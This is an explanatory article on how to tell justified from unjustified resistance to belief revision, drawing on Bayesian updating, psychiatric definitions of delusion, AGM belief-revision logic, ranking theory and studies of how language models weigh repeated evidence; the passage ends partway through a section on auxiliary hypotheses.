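# Telling justified from unjustified resistance to belief revision in learning systems

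## Why firmness alone does not show whether a belief is justified

Belief revision is the process by which a person or a machine changes its beliefs in response to new information. Logicians, philosophers, psychiatrists and computer scientists all study it, and all of them encounter beliefs that hardly change. Some of these beliefs are well supported. Centuries of observation support the claim that the Earth orbits the Sun, so one odd measurement should not cast doubt on it. Other beliefs persist with almost no support, as when a patient is certain that an impostor has replaced their spouse. Someone who sees only that a belief survives an objection cannot tell whether the belief is justified.

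### Belief, evidence and resistance

To believe a claim is to treat it as true when reasoning and acting. Beliefs come in degrees, and a credence expresses the degree as a probability between 0 and 1. The degree can also be written as odds. A credence of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and odds of *n* to 1 correspond to a credence of *n*/(*n* + 1).

Evidence for a claim is anything more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable. Suppose a test for an infection comes out positive in 80% of people who have it and 20% of people who do not. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 4. A negative result has a ratio of 1/4, which makes it equally strong evidence against infection. Bayes' theorem turns these numbers into a rule for changing one's mind:

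odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A patient who starts at odds of 1 to 9 (credence 0.1) should move to 4 to 9 (about 0.31) after a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 4. With several pieces of evidence, one can multiply the odds by each ratio in turn only if the pieces are independent, meaning that, given the truth or falsity of the claim, one result carries no information about the next.

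Resistance to revision is how little a belief changes in response to evidence against it. Some resistance follows from Bayes' theorem itself. A negative test result that divides the odds by four lowers a credence of 0.5 to 0.2, but lowers a credence of 0.99 only to 0.96. A learner can therefore follow the theorem exactly and still look stubborn. Its resistance is justified if it is no greater than its evidence and the reliability of its sources warrant, so an observer needs to know something about both before calling it unjustified.

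Credence alone does not determine how firmly a belief will hold. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied 12 language models on claims about city locations, medicines and word meanings. For each claim that a model believed, they used the model's internal activity to estimate how often the belief would survive if the model took as given another claim that it did not reject. Credence predicted less than half of the variation in this score (the medians ran from 39% to 47%, depending on the subject). When they compared beliefs matched for credence, the less stable ones moved further on average under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. Stability is therefore a real property distinct from confidence. But a stable belief can still be unjustified, because the beliefs it fits with may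 be no better founded than it is.

### What counts as a learning system

A learning system here is anything that holds beliefs and changes them in response to information. The logician's ideal agent, which stores a set of sentences and adds or removes them, qualifies by definition, as does the Bayesian agent, which stores credences and updates them by multiplying odds. People qualify in the ordinary sense of the word. Trained neural networks are harder to classify, especially language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained further to give useful answers.

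Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model trained only to predict sequences could still have beliefs. Sceptics who deny this, they say, confuse what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth, at least some of the time, and a network might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict. Whether any network does is an empirical question. They propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: it should be accurate, cohere with the model's other such states, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model writes. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

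One can also test for beliefs using only a model's behavior. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains (kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments), with 16 different questions and decisions about every case. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, read as a credence, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, but its predictions were much worse for weaker models. In the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power, which suggests an easy way to measure their credences.

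When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason before answering, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which line of reasoning a run happened to produce. A belief attributed to the model is therefore partly specific to one conversation.

Asking whether a model is justified in resisting revision does not require assuming that it has consciousness or a human-like mind. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) counts a model as believing a claim if it endorses the claim, offers reasons for it and draws inferences from it. This deliberately thin notion of belief is enough for asking whether the model revises a belief when it should. The paper also separates certainty from centrality, which is how much else would have to change if the belief turned out false. Giving up the belief that the Moon landings happened would mean rejecting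 a large part of the historical record and the institutions that produced it. A belief this central can be hard to shift even when nobody feels especially sure of it.

### False, unfounded, unresponsive

People often confuse three faults that a belief can have: being false, being unfounded (never properly supported), and being unresponsive (not changing when the evidence warrants it).

Three people can all be completely sure that the last train leaves at 23:40, yet their beliefs can have different faults. A commuter read the time on the official timetable, but a strike has cancelled the train. The commuter's belief is well founded but false, and the commuter will drop it on seeing the cancellation notice. A tourist is guessing, without having looked at a timetable. The guess happens to be right, and the tourist would drop it at once if a timetable gave another time, so the belief's only fault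 is that it is unfounded. A student read the timetable correctly, then heard from two members of staff, who had misread next week's schedule, that the train now leaves at 23:10. The student has no way of knowing about their mistake and should have some doubt, but has none. The student's belief is true and was well supported at first, but it is unresponsive to new evidence.

All three would give the same answer if asked how sure they are. The last two faults are easier to confuse because both concern evidence. Whether a belief is unfounded depends on what happened before it took hold, while whether it is unresponsive depends on what happens afterwards. A belief that collapses at any sign of disapproval is also unresponsive, since responding to evidence means moving by a fitting amount as well as in the right direction.

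A language model may keep its answer under challenge because it has failed to register the challenge, not because it has judged it weak. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three small open models about climate change while the user expressed varying degrees of doubt. Llama asserted the scientific consensus more strongly as the doubt grew, while Mistral's answers barely changed. Cheon then trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether the user had sounded neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were 100% accurate for Llama and for Qwen, the third model, but only 72% accurate for Mistral, which suggests that Mistral was steady largely because it had failed to register the doubt. A user's scepticism alone is hardly evidence about the climate, so keeping the same answer was reasonable, and Mistral's answers alone could not have shown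 whether it had registered the doubt. This interpretation is plausible but not settled, because Cheon's attempt to show that the internal signal causes the behaviour was inconclusive, and Mistral did react once the pressure had built up over five turns.

### How psychiatry defines delusion

The standard example of a belief that resists revision for bad reasons is the delusion. The glossary of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5, 2013) includes all three faults in its definition. A delusion is "a false belief". It is unfounded, because it rests on "incorrect inference about external reality". It is also unresponsive, because the person holds it firmly despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. The entry exempts beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture, such as articles of religious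 faith. This exemption matches none of the three faults, because how common a belief is does not determine whether it is true, well supported or open to revision. The entry also counts a value judgement as a delusion only if it is too extreme to be credible.

*Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* divides the very similar DSM-IV wording differently, into falsity, conviction and incorrigibility. This makes firmness a mark of delusion in its own right, which seems wrong if the commuter can be as convinced as any patient.

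Falsity is the weakest part of the definition of delusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) reports an objection from the cognitive scientist Max Coltheart, who asks why a true belief could not be a delusion if the believer had no good reason for it. The case report *When Delusion Becomes Reality* describes a patient whose belief came close to this. For six years the patient was unshakeably convinced, based on expenses and small changes in routine, that their spouse was unfaithful. Parts of the belief later proved true. The report still counts it as delusional because it went far beyond the evidence the patient had at the start.

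DSM-5 puts less emphasis on falsity outside its glossary. Where it describes the symptoms of psychotic disorders, it calls delusions "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *I was trying to save the world*, a study of meditators, quotes the same wording from the manual's later text revision. This description leaves unresponsiveness to evidence as the only criterion, which is too broad, because a well-supported belief that does not change after one contrary finding may look just as fixed.

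A better starting point is a definition from Ryan McKay and colleagues, which *The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions* quotes. Under this definition, a delusion is held with a degree of firmness "utterly unwarranted by the evidence at hand" and harms the person's daily life. The harm matters to a clinician but has no obvious counterpart in a language model, for which "delusion" is at best an analogy. The firmness criterion applies well to both. Because it compares firmness with evidence instead of treating firmness as a symptom, only someone who knows what the evidence was can apply it.

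### Ten reports, or one report ten times

A constructed example shows how much that requirement matters. Two learners, A and B, start at even odds on the same claim. Learner A reads ten independent reports supporting the claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, which multiply to give odds of 1024 to 1. Learner B reads one such report ten times, mistakes each reading for new evidence, and also arrives at 1024 to 1. Both then receive one new, independent report against the claim, which is four times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true.

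| | Learner A | Learner B | What B's evidence warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 1 (0.5) | 1 to 1 (0.5) | 1 to 1 (0.5) |
| After the supporting reports | 1024 to 1 (0.999) | 1024 to 1 (0.999) | 2 to 1 (0.667) |
| After the contrary report | 256 to 1 (0.996) | 256 to 1 (0.996) | 1 to 2 (0.333) |

A and B are equally confident now and respond to the challenge in the same way. But A is justified throughout, while B ends up nearly certain of something it should now think is more likely false than true.

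B handled the contrary report correctly, dividing its odds by four just as A did. Its mistake was being too confident before the report arrived. B's evidence supported a credence of only 0.667, so its belief was unfounded in degree, meaning that nothing supported the confidence above that level.

More challenges of the same sort would not distinguish the learners. Five independent contrary reports of that strength would bring both to even odds, since 4^5 = 1024. Reading them the same contrary report five times would separate them, but it would make B, the unjustified learner, look like the open-minded one. A would count the report once and stay at 256 to 1, while B would count it every time and fall to even odds.

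Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves a general version of the difficulty. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and two reports support it, each correct 70% of the time. The right credence is 0.70 if the second report is a copy of the first, and about 0.845 if the two are independent. A rule that uses only the reports must assign the same credence in both cases, so it will be off by at least 0.072 in one of them. Similar wording may suggest copying, but independent observers sometimes write alike and a copyist can rephrase.

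Real evidence also falls between full independence and full dependence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to. As the dependence between the reports increases, the number falls from 3 to 1.70, then 1.27, then 1.

Shao and colleagues also found that capable language models need not make B's mistake. They told the models exactly how the reports depended on each other, then added an instruction to count each source only once. When reports from the same source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse by almost exactly as much as a perfect reasoner's would under the same rule. Without the instruction, they had evidently been weighing those reports about right.

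Models often have no such description, and some of them then behave more like B. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models false claims about invented people, so the reports were nearly all the evidence the models had. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reprints under different outlets' names. For phi4, another small model, the share rose from 21% to 90%. Telling either model that the reprints came from one wire story made no significant difference, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once it was told. Even the small models do not multiply as mechanically as B, since ten copies persuaded them less often than three. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that most of the models it tested gave exact repetitions much less weight than separate messages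 would get. B therefore exaggerates something that does happen, and the conditions for it are common. Metales and colleagues found near-copies at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 news articles, which they regard as a lower bound.

An observer cannot tell A from B by the credence and its reaction to one contrary report alone, so researchers have tried four other kinds of test. Tests of content examine what the system believes, for instance whether the belief includes a ready explanation for any evidence against it. Tests of response vary the challenge and check whether the credence changes as much as the evidence warrants. Tests of growth track how the belief and related beliefs formed and gained strength. Tests of provenance trace the belief's support back to its sources, which in B's case would require a record that the ten reports were really a single report.

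## Logical models of belief revision and what they leave open

Logic supplies the simplest models of how a belief comes to resist revision, because they set credences aside and treat belief as all or nothing. The best known is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. AGM and its descendants still form the core of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

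### The AGM model

In AGM, an agent's beliefs form a *belief set*, a set of sentences that contains everything its members logically imply. No one can draw all of those conclusions, so the philosopher Isaac Levi took the set to contain what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has drawn them.

A belief set can change in three ways. *Expansion* adds a sentence, along with its consequences, and removes nothing. *Contraction* removes a sentence, and enough other beliefs that the remainder no longer implies it. *Revision* adds a sentence and removes only what it must to keep the set consistent. To revise by *p*, the agent contracts by not-*p* and then expands by *p*. Expansion involves no choices, so contraction is the only difficult step.

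AGM lists postulates that any rational method of revision should satisfy, without prescribing one method. The two ideas behind them that matter most here are *success* and *minimal change*. Success requires an agent that revises by *p* to end up believing *p*, and minimal change requires it to keep as many of its old beliefs as it can. When *p* is compatible with the old beliefs, the postulates require the revised set to be exactly the old set expanded by *p*.

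When *p* contradicts the old beliefs, the postulates constrain revision much less. An agent could respond to every contradiction by discarding its entire belief set and keeping only *p* and its consequences, and still satisfy the postulates. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, count this among the model's weak points.

The Recovery postulate expresses minimal change for contraction by requiring that an agent who removes a belief and then adds it back regains all its old beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source reports that she had a child. Recovery would require the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although only the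 novel supported those beliefs.

The success postulate requires an AGM agent to accept the new sentence, so the agent cannot resist the sentence itself. Freund and Lehmann state the underlying assumption that the agent must have some good reason to trust the new information over its old theory, but the model does not represent that reason. The agent can show resistance only in choosing which old beliefs to drop when several of them jointly conflict with the new sentence.

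### Which belief goes first

Gärdenfors and Makinson represented this choice by an ordering called *epistemic entrenchment*. (Studies of language models sometimes use "entrenchment" for drift towards one's existing view; here it means only the logical ordering.) The ordering has to satisfy five postulates:

- **Transitivity:** if *q* is at least as entrenched as *p*, and *r* at least as entrenched as *q*, then *r* is at least as entrenched as *p*.
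- **Dominance:** if *p* implies *q*, then *q* is at least as entrenched as *p*, since nobody can give up *q* and consistently keep *p*.
- **Conjunctiveness:** "*p* and *q*" is at least as entrenched as one of its two parts. Together with Dominance, this makes it exactly as entrenched as the weaker part.
- **Minimality:** if the belief set is consistent, the sentences outside it are exactly those at the bottom of the ordering.
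- **Maximality:** only logical truths are at the top.

The ordering then determines every contraction. When the agent contracts by *p*, and *p* is not a logical truth, it keeps a belief *q* exactly when "*p* or *q*" is more entrenched than *p*. "*p* or *q*" is equivalent to "if not *p*, then *q*", so the agent keeps *q* if it is more firmly committed to "*q* holds even if *p* is false" than to *p*.

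A simpler rule, which keeps *q* when *p* is given up only if *q* is more entrenched than *p*, would remove too many beliefs. Of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one could not be given up without losing the other. But someone who believes that their car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other.

Suppose Nora believes that a gallery is municipal, that it is closed on Mondays if it is municipal, and that it has a café. She therefore also believes that it is closed on Mondays. The first three beliefs, which she holds in their own right, form a *belief base*, and numerical ranks can express how entrenched each one is. In *Applying Maxi-adjustment to Adaptive Information Filtering Agents*, Lau, ter Hofstede and Bruza use a method by the computer scientist Mary-Anne Williams to extend such ranks to everything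 the base implies. A consequence gets the largest rank *j* for which the base beliefs ranked *j* or higher imply it. It therefore has the same rank as the lowest-ranked belief in the best argument for it.

Nora ranks "municipal" at 1, the conditional at 3 and the café at 2. "Closed on Mondays" depends on both "municipal" and the conditional, so it gets the lower of their ranks, 1. One Monday she finds the gallery open. To revise, she must first contract by "closed on Mondays", so she keeps each belief only if "closed on Mondays, or this belief" ranks above 1. Each of these compound sentences has the same rank as the belief it contains. Omar has the same three beliefs but swaps the ranks of "municipal" and the conditional.

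| Belief | Nora's rank | Nora's outcome | Omar's rank | Omar's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gallery is municipal | 1 | gives it up | 3 | keeps it |
| If it is municipal, it is closed on Mondays | 3 | keeps it | 1 | gives it up |
| The gallery has a café | 2 | keeps it | 2 | keeps it |

After both add "open on Mondays" to their beliefs, Nora concludes that the gallery is not municipal, while Omar still thinks it is and concludes that the conditional was wrong. Nora keeps her belief about the café only because she ranked it high enough. If she had ranked it at 1, she would have given it up too, although the gallery's opening hours have nothing to do with the café.

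Gärdenfors proposed that the ranks measure how useful a belief is in inquiry. Someone who must choose between a law of nature and a single factual statement should generally keep the law, because it explains more. This policy is sensible, but explanatory usefulness is different from evidence. A conspiracy theory can seem to explain a great deal to the person who holds it.

### Same beliefs, different revisions

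Nora and Omar started with identical belief sets and received identical information but ended up with different beliefs, and neither made a logical mistake. This is a problem for AGM's basic picture, in which the result of a revision depends only on the belief set and the new sentence. Friedman and Halpern's *Belief Revision* gives an example in which two agents both believe *p* and *q*, then learn that *p* and *q* are not both true. If one agent is surer of *p* and the other of *q*, they should give up different beliefs. An agent's *epistemic state*, meaning everything that determines how it will revise, must therefore contain more than its beliefs.

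A model of belief revision might include how beliefs depend on each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the belief about Smith independently, but Bob holds it only because he thinks she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to. A truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each belief, records these dependencies explicitly.

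The epistemic state must also record confirmation. Under AGM, learning something one already believes changes nothing. Friedman and Halpern show why this is inadequate. Suppose a hiker trusts both a map and a guide, but trusts the guide more. On learning that one of them is wrong, the hiker stops trusting the map. If the hiker had first checked the map against the landscape and found it correct, the hiker should stop trusting the guide instead. The check adds nothing to the hiker's beliefs about the map and the guide, but it changes which one the hiker should keep trusting. Past support can therefore justify later resistance even when the belief set contains no record of it.

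Once the state includes an ordering, a revision has to produce a new ordering as well as new beliefs, or the agent will have no way to make the next revision. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed that a revision by *p* should preserve the order among situations where *p* is true and the order among those where *p* is false. Freund and Lehmann proved that one of the postulates expressing this idea contradicts AGM. The contradiction disappears if revision applies to epistemic states instead of belief sets.

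The choice of ordering rule can make someone drop a belief for no apparent reason. *Natural revision*, proposed by Craig Boutilier, moves the most plausible situations that fit the new information to the top of the ordering and leaves the rest in place. Suppose someone sees an animal that looks like a bird, then sees that it is red, and then hears from an expert that it is a mammal. Under natural revision they stop believing that it is red, although the expert said nothing about its colour.

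### Ranking functions: how many objections a belief can absorb

An ordering shows which belief to give up first but not how much evidence is needed to remove it. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *ranking theory* adds numbers to calculate this. A ranking function κ gives every possible situation a degree of disbelief, which is a natural number or infinity, and at least one situation gets 0. The rank of a claim is the lowest rank among the situations in which it is true. An agent believes *A* when κ(not-*A*) is above 0, and the value of κ(not-*A*) is the firmness of the belief.

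The two-sided rank, κ(not-*A*) − κ(*A*), puts belief and disbelief on one scale. It is positive if the agent believes *A*, negative if the agent disbelieves *A*, and 0 if the agent suspends judgement.

*Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, describes learning as a shift in which the evidence improves its position by *n* ranks, where *n* is the strength of the information. The distances between ranks stay the same among the situations that fit the evidence, and among those that do not. If an agent believes *A* with firmness 3 and receives a series of independent reports, each of strength 1, that *A* is false, each report raises the rank of *A* by 1 relative to not-*A*. The agent then subtracts the lower rank from both, so that one of them is 0 again. The first report changes the ranks of *A* and not-*A* from 0 and 3 to 1 and 3, and the subtraction then makes them 0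 and 2.

| Reports against *A* | κ(*A*) | κ(not-*A*) | Two-sided rank of *A* | Attitude to *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | belief |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | belief |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | belief |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | suspended judgement |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | disbelief |

The first two reports each had their full effect, but an observer who asked only "do you believe *A*?" would see no reaction to them and might call the agent stubborn.

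The example depends on what "strength 1" means. In the version of Spohn's rule that Friedman and Halpern discuss, the number is how firmly the agent believes the new information *after* the revision. A single report with strength 1 then leaves the agent believing not-*A* with firmness 1, however firmly it believed *A* before. Darwiche and Pearl used this version and always set the number to 1 for newly accepted information, a choice that Friedman and Halpern find unmotivated. A belief's firmness therefore helps predict how the belief will change only if we also know the update rule.

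This arithmetic, like the multiplication of odds, relies on the reports being independent. An agent that counted one report four times would reach the same value, −1.

### Refusing new information

An agent that satisfies Success must accept every new sentence, but people often reject new information, and often sensibly. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. The scientist drops a 5-kilogram textbook and a 500-milligram novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One such experiment probably would not persuade the scientist that weight makes no difference, though repeated experiments might.

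To represent outright refusal, logicians dropped Success and developed models of *non-prioritized* revision, in which new information does not automatically take priority over old beliefs. In David Makinson's *screened revision* (1997), the agent has a set of core beliefs that are immune to revision. It accepts a new sentence only if the sentence is consistent with these beliefs, and it keeps all of them when it revises. In *credibility-limited revision*, the agent revises in the usual way if the new sentence belongs to a set *C* of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged. In *selective revision*, the agent can accept only part of the new information.

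Researchers are still working out how these models relate to AGM. Sauerwald (2024), in *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces*, considers agents who may hold inconsistent beliefs. In that setting no AGM operator is credibility-limited, so Sauerwald defines a wider class that includes every AGM operator.

These models can describe both a mathematician who will not give up arithmetic and a patient who will not give up the belief that an impostor has replaced their spouse. The logic is the same in both cases because the models take the core beliefs and the set *C* as given. Justified resistance ought to depend also on the source of a sentence, but *C* contains only the sentences themselves. In the basic model, an agent that finds a sentence incredible must reject it whether it comes from a stranger or from ten independent laboratories.

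The success postulate can also survive if one changes what counts as the new information. Friedman and Halpern suggest treating an unreliable sensor's reading as the observation and the state of the world as something the agent infers from it. An agent told by a doctor that the spouse is no impostor would then accept "the doctor told me this" as evidence but could still doubt what the doctor said. AGM has no place for this distinction. Friedman and Halpern point out in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that it treats an observation as carrying no information beyond its own content. It therefore leaves out what a trekker in Nepal may learn about cable television there from seeing on a screen that it is raining in Boston.

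### What a revision method can ever reach

If the postulates cannot separate a good ranking from a bad one, perhaps we can judge the method of revision instead. A method that could never abandon some belief, regardless of what the agent learned, would be suspect whatever the belief. In *Iterated belief revision*, Liberatore (2025) asks which states of belief a revision operator can reach. A state is an ordering that sorts possible situations into classes, from most to least believed. The *flat* ordering has a single class and represents complete ignorance. Liberatore defines nine "abilities", each of which an operator has if a suitable sequence of revisions always exists.

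| Ability | What some sequence of revisions can always do |
|---|---|
| Fully plastic | turn any ordering into any other |
| Plastic | turn any ordering into any ordering except the flat one |
| Learnable | turn the flat ordering into any other |
| Amnesic | turn any ordering into the flat one |
| Damascan | turn any ordering into its exact reverse |
| Correcting | make situation *I* more believed than *J*, for any *I* and *J* |
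| Equating | make situations *I* and *J* equally believed, for any *I* and *J* |
| Believer | make any chosen set of situations the most believed class |
| Dogmatic | put any chosen set on top and all other situations together in one class below |

Liberatore analysed ten operators, assuming a finite language with at least two variables, and found that none is fully plastic. Part of the reason is that no operator can be amnesic, meaning able to return an agent to having no opinions, if it obeys Success (the agent always accepts what it learns) and leaves the ordering unchanged when the agent learns a tautology.

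The ten operators fall into three groups. Natural revision, restrained revision and lexicographic revision (which ranks every situation that fits the new information above every situation that does not) are learnable and damascan but not equating. Very radical, severe, moderate severe and deep severe revision are plastic, and therefore equating, but not amnesic. Plain severe, full meet and radical revision are equating and dogmatic but neither learnable nor damascan. Of these three, only radical revision is amnesic.

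The equating ability matters most for resistance. An operator that splits classes but never merges them lacks this ability. Suppose an agent using lexicographic revision has come to think one suspect more likely to be guilty than another. Later evidence can reverse that ranking, but it can never make the agent think them equally likely again, even if the evidence supports this. In the ranking example above, by contrast, the third report made *A* and not-*A* equally plausible.

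For Liberatore, whether an agent needs one of these abilities depends on the setting, and some can do harm. The definitions require only that *some* sequence of revisions leads to the new state, and that sequence could be long and contrived, or consist of falsehoods. An agent with a plastic operator can therefore keep a false belief despite all the evidence it will ever receive.

### Whether a stubborn learner still finds the truth

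A stricter test feeds the learner true data and checks where it ends up. In *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023) use a framework from learning theory that starts with a set of possible worlds, at most countably many, and a set of propositions that the learner could observe. One of the worlds is actual. The learner receives an endless stream of observations, which is *sound* if everything in it is true in the actual world and *complete* if every observable truth appears in it at some point. A learner *identifies* a world in the limit if, on every sound and complete stream for that world, it eventually settles on that world alone and never revises that conclusion. It identifies a set of worlds if it identifies every world in the set.

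A revision method is *universal* if it succeeds on every problem of this kind that any learner could solve. The paper uses an earlier theorem by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, which shows that lexicographic revision is universal, and so is *conditioning*, which deletes every world that conflicts with an observation. Minimal revision, also called natural revision, is not universal. Reachability does not distinguish natural from lexicographic revision, since they have the same abilities on Liberatore's list. Both can reach the right state through some sequence of revisions, but only lexicographic revision reliably reaches it from true data.

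Papadamos and Gierasimczuk then model confirmation bias with a *stubbornness function*, which gives each proposition *p* a whole number *D*(*p*). A learner who believes *p* ignores the observation not-*p* until it has arrived *D*(*p*) times. For an unbiased learner, *D*(*p*) is 1 for every *p*. (Their formula counts only earlier arrivals, so taken literally it requires one more.) They prove that each of the three methods, without the bias, can identify everything its biased version can, and more. Biased conditioning and biased lexicographic revision are therefore not universal.

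A small case, adapted from their proof, shows what goes wrong. There are two yes-or-no questions, hence four possible worlds, and the stubbornness is 2 for every proposition. The learner initially believes that both answers are yes, but the answer to question one is no. The stream contains that fact once and then repeats the answer to question two forever. Although the stream is sound and complete, the learner never corrects its mistake because the decisive observation doesn't come a second time. Unbiased conditioning would have reached the right answer from the single observation.

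Stubbornness slows learning but does no lasting damage on a "fat" stream, in which every truth recurs infinitely often. But waiting for repetition is a crude safeguard, since repeated reports may be copies rather than independent observations. It can still be reasonable where single observations are unreliable. For example, a login system that permits three wrong passwords before locking an account is deliberately stubborn, because owners sometimes mistype.

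How well a method performs therefore depends on the data. If the learner misreads its observations for a while and then receives a full, correct stream, lexicographic revision remains universal, but conditioning can fail because one misreading may permanently delete the actual world. In simulations with about five worlds and twelve observable propositions, unbiased conditioning found the actual world in 94–98% of tests, lexicographic revision in 97–99% and minimal revision in 77–82%. Biased methods generally did worse, except for a form of anchoring bias in which the learner breaks ties by picking one of the most plausible worlds at random. When learners could make only a limited number of revisions, those with this bias outperformed unbiased ones because they reached a definite answer sooner.

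Identification in the limit has no deadline, so a universal method may keep a false belief for any finite length of time. The test therefore cannot establish whether an agent is justified today in holding firmly to a particular belief.

### The ordering is an input

Even a universal method needs the right starting point, because the definition requires only that *some* initial plausibility ordering lead to the truth. Suppose a caretaker knows that a building has either only mice or both mice and rats, and can observe only signs of mice and signs of rats. A caretaker who starts with "only mice" will correct the belief at the first sign of a rat if there are any. One who starts with "mice and rats" in a building without rats will see only signs of mice, which never contradict the belief in rats. Both caretakers use the same universal method on complete data, but the second stays wrong permanently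 because of the initial ordering.

The entrenchment postulates relate ranks to each other and to logic, so that a claim never outranks its own consequences. They do not require a high rank to reflect evidence, so they do not help to choose an ordering. Nora's and Omar's rankings both satisfy them, and Omar's would do so even if his certainty that the gallery is municipal came from a dream.

Ranking theory has the same gap, though its numbers are not arbitrary. Kern-Isberner and colleagues report that one can measure an agent's ranks by observing how its beliefs change as it gives up one belief and then another, provided the agent follows the theory. The measurement fixes the ranks only up to a multiplicative constant, so it is unclear how to compare one agent's firmness of 3 with another's. It shows how firmly the agent holds a belief, but not where that firmness came from.

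Ranking theory's notion of a reason also can't separate justified from unjustified resistance. In ranking theory, *A* is a reason for *B* if the agent's two-sided rank for *B* is higher given *A* than given not-*A*. By this definition, a passing car is a reason to believe in a surveillance plot for anyone who ranks the plot higher given the car than given no car. Kern-Isberner and colleagues acknowledge that this notion is entirely relative to the agent's state of belief, and they consider it an open question whether a more objective one is possible.

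Ranks can rest on evidence, but that evidence has to come from outside the logic. Lau and colleagues designed a program that filters web pages for a user and calculates ranks from the pages the user has accepted or rejected. In one example, the belief that the user does not want pages about sculpture has a rank of 0.785. Further rejections then give the belief that the user does not want pages about art a rank of 0.856. The program raises the sculpture belief to 0.856 as well, without new evidence about sculpture, because it stores the rule that sculpture is a kind of art. The researchers entered that rule by hand and ranked it above 0.856. The rule is sensible, but a mistaken rule with the same rank would have raised the sculpture belief just as far.

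## When probability theory permits a belief to stand firm

Logical models of belief revision take an agent's ranking of beliefs as given. Bayesian models instead calculate how firm a belief ought to be from a starting credence, the *prior*, and the evidence received since. Anyone who accepts the prior can therefore work out how much resistance to revision is justified.

### Adding up the evidence

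Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' theorem into addition:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

With logarithms to base 2, even odds become 0, and a report that is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false adds 1. Learner A read ten such reports and ended up with log-odds of 10. A contrary report with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 subtracts 2 whatever the prior, but its effect on the credence varies greatly with the prior.

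| Log-odds before | Credence before | Log-odds after | Credence after | Fall in credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 3 | 0.889 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 8 | 0.996 | 0.003 |

Evidence with a given likelihood ratio shifts a Bayesian's log-odds by the same amount however confident the Bayesian already is. The belief seems to resist evidence only when we express it as a credence, because near 1 even a large change in log-odds changes the credence very little.

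A belief that rests on a lot of independent evidence should move little in response to one contrary report. If thirty independent reports each double the odds, the odds rise from even to about a billion to one. One contrary report of the same strength cancels one of the thirty, which leaves the odds at about half a billion to one.

An observer who records only which hypothesis someone favours will see even less movement. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the prior above which neither outcome of a single test can change which of two hypotheses a Bayesian favours. For the infection test described earlier, which gives the right result 80% of the time, that prior is 0.8. Anyone who starts out more than 80% sure of infection should still think it more likely than not after a negative result.

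The likelihood ratio usually depends on a learner's other beliefs. This complicates testing for unjustified resistance by comparing the learner's change in log-odds with the logarithm of that ratio.

### Neptune, Vulcan and who takes the blame

After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers noticed that its orbit did not match Newton's theory of gravitation. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would explain the mismatch. A year later observers found the planet, Neptune, by telescope.

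The failed prediction depended on both Newton's theory and an assumption about which bodies were pulling on Uranus. Philosophers call an assumption that connects a theory to observations an *auxiliary hypothesis*. When a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of its auxiliary hypotheses must be wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

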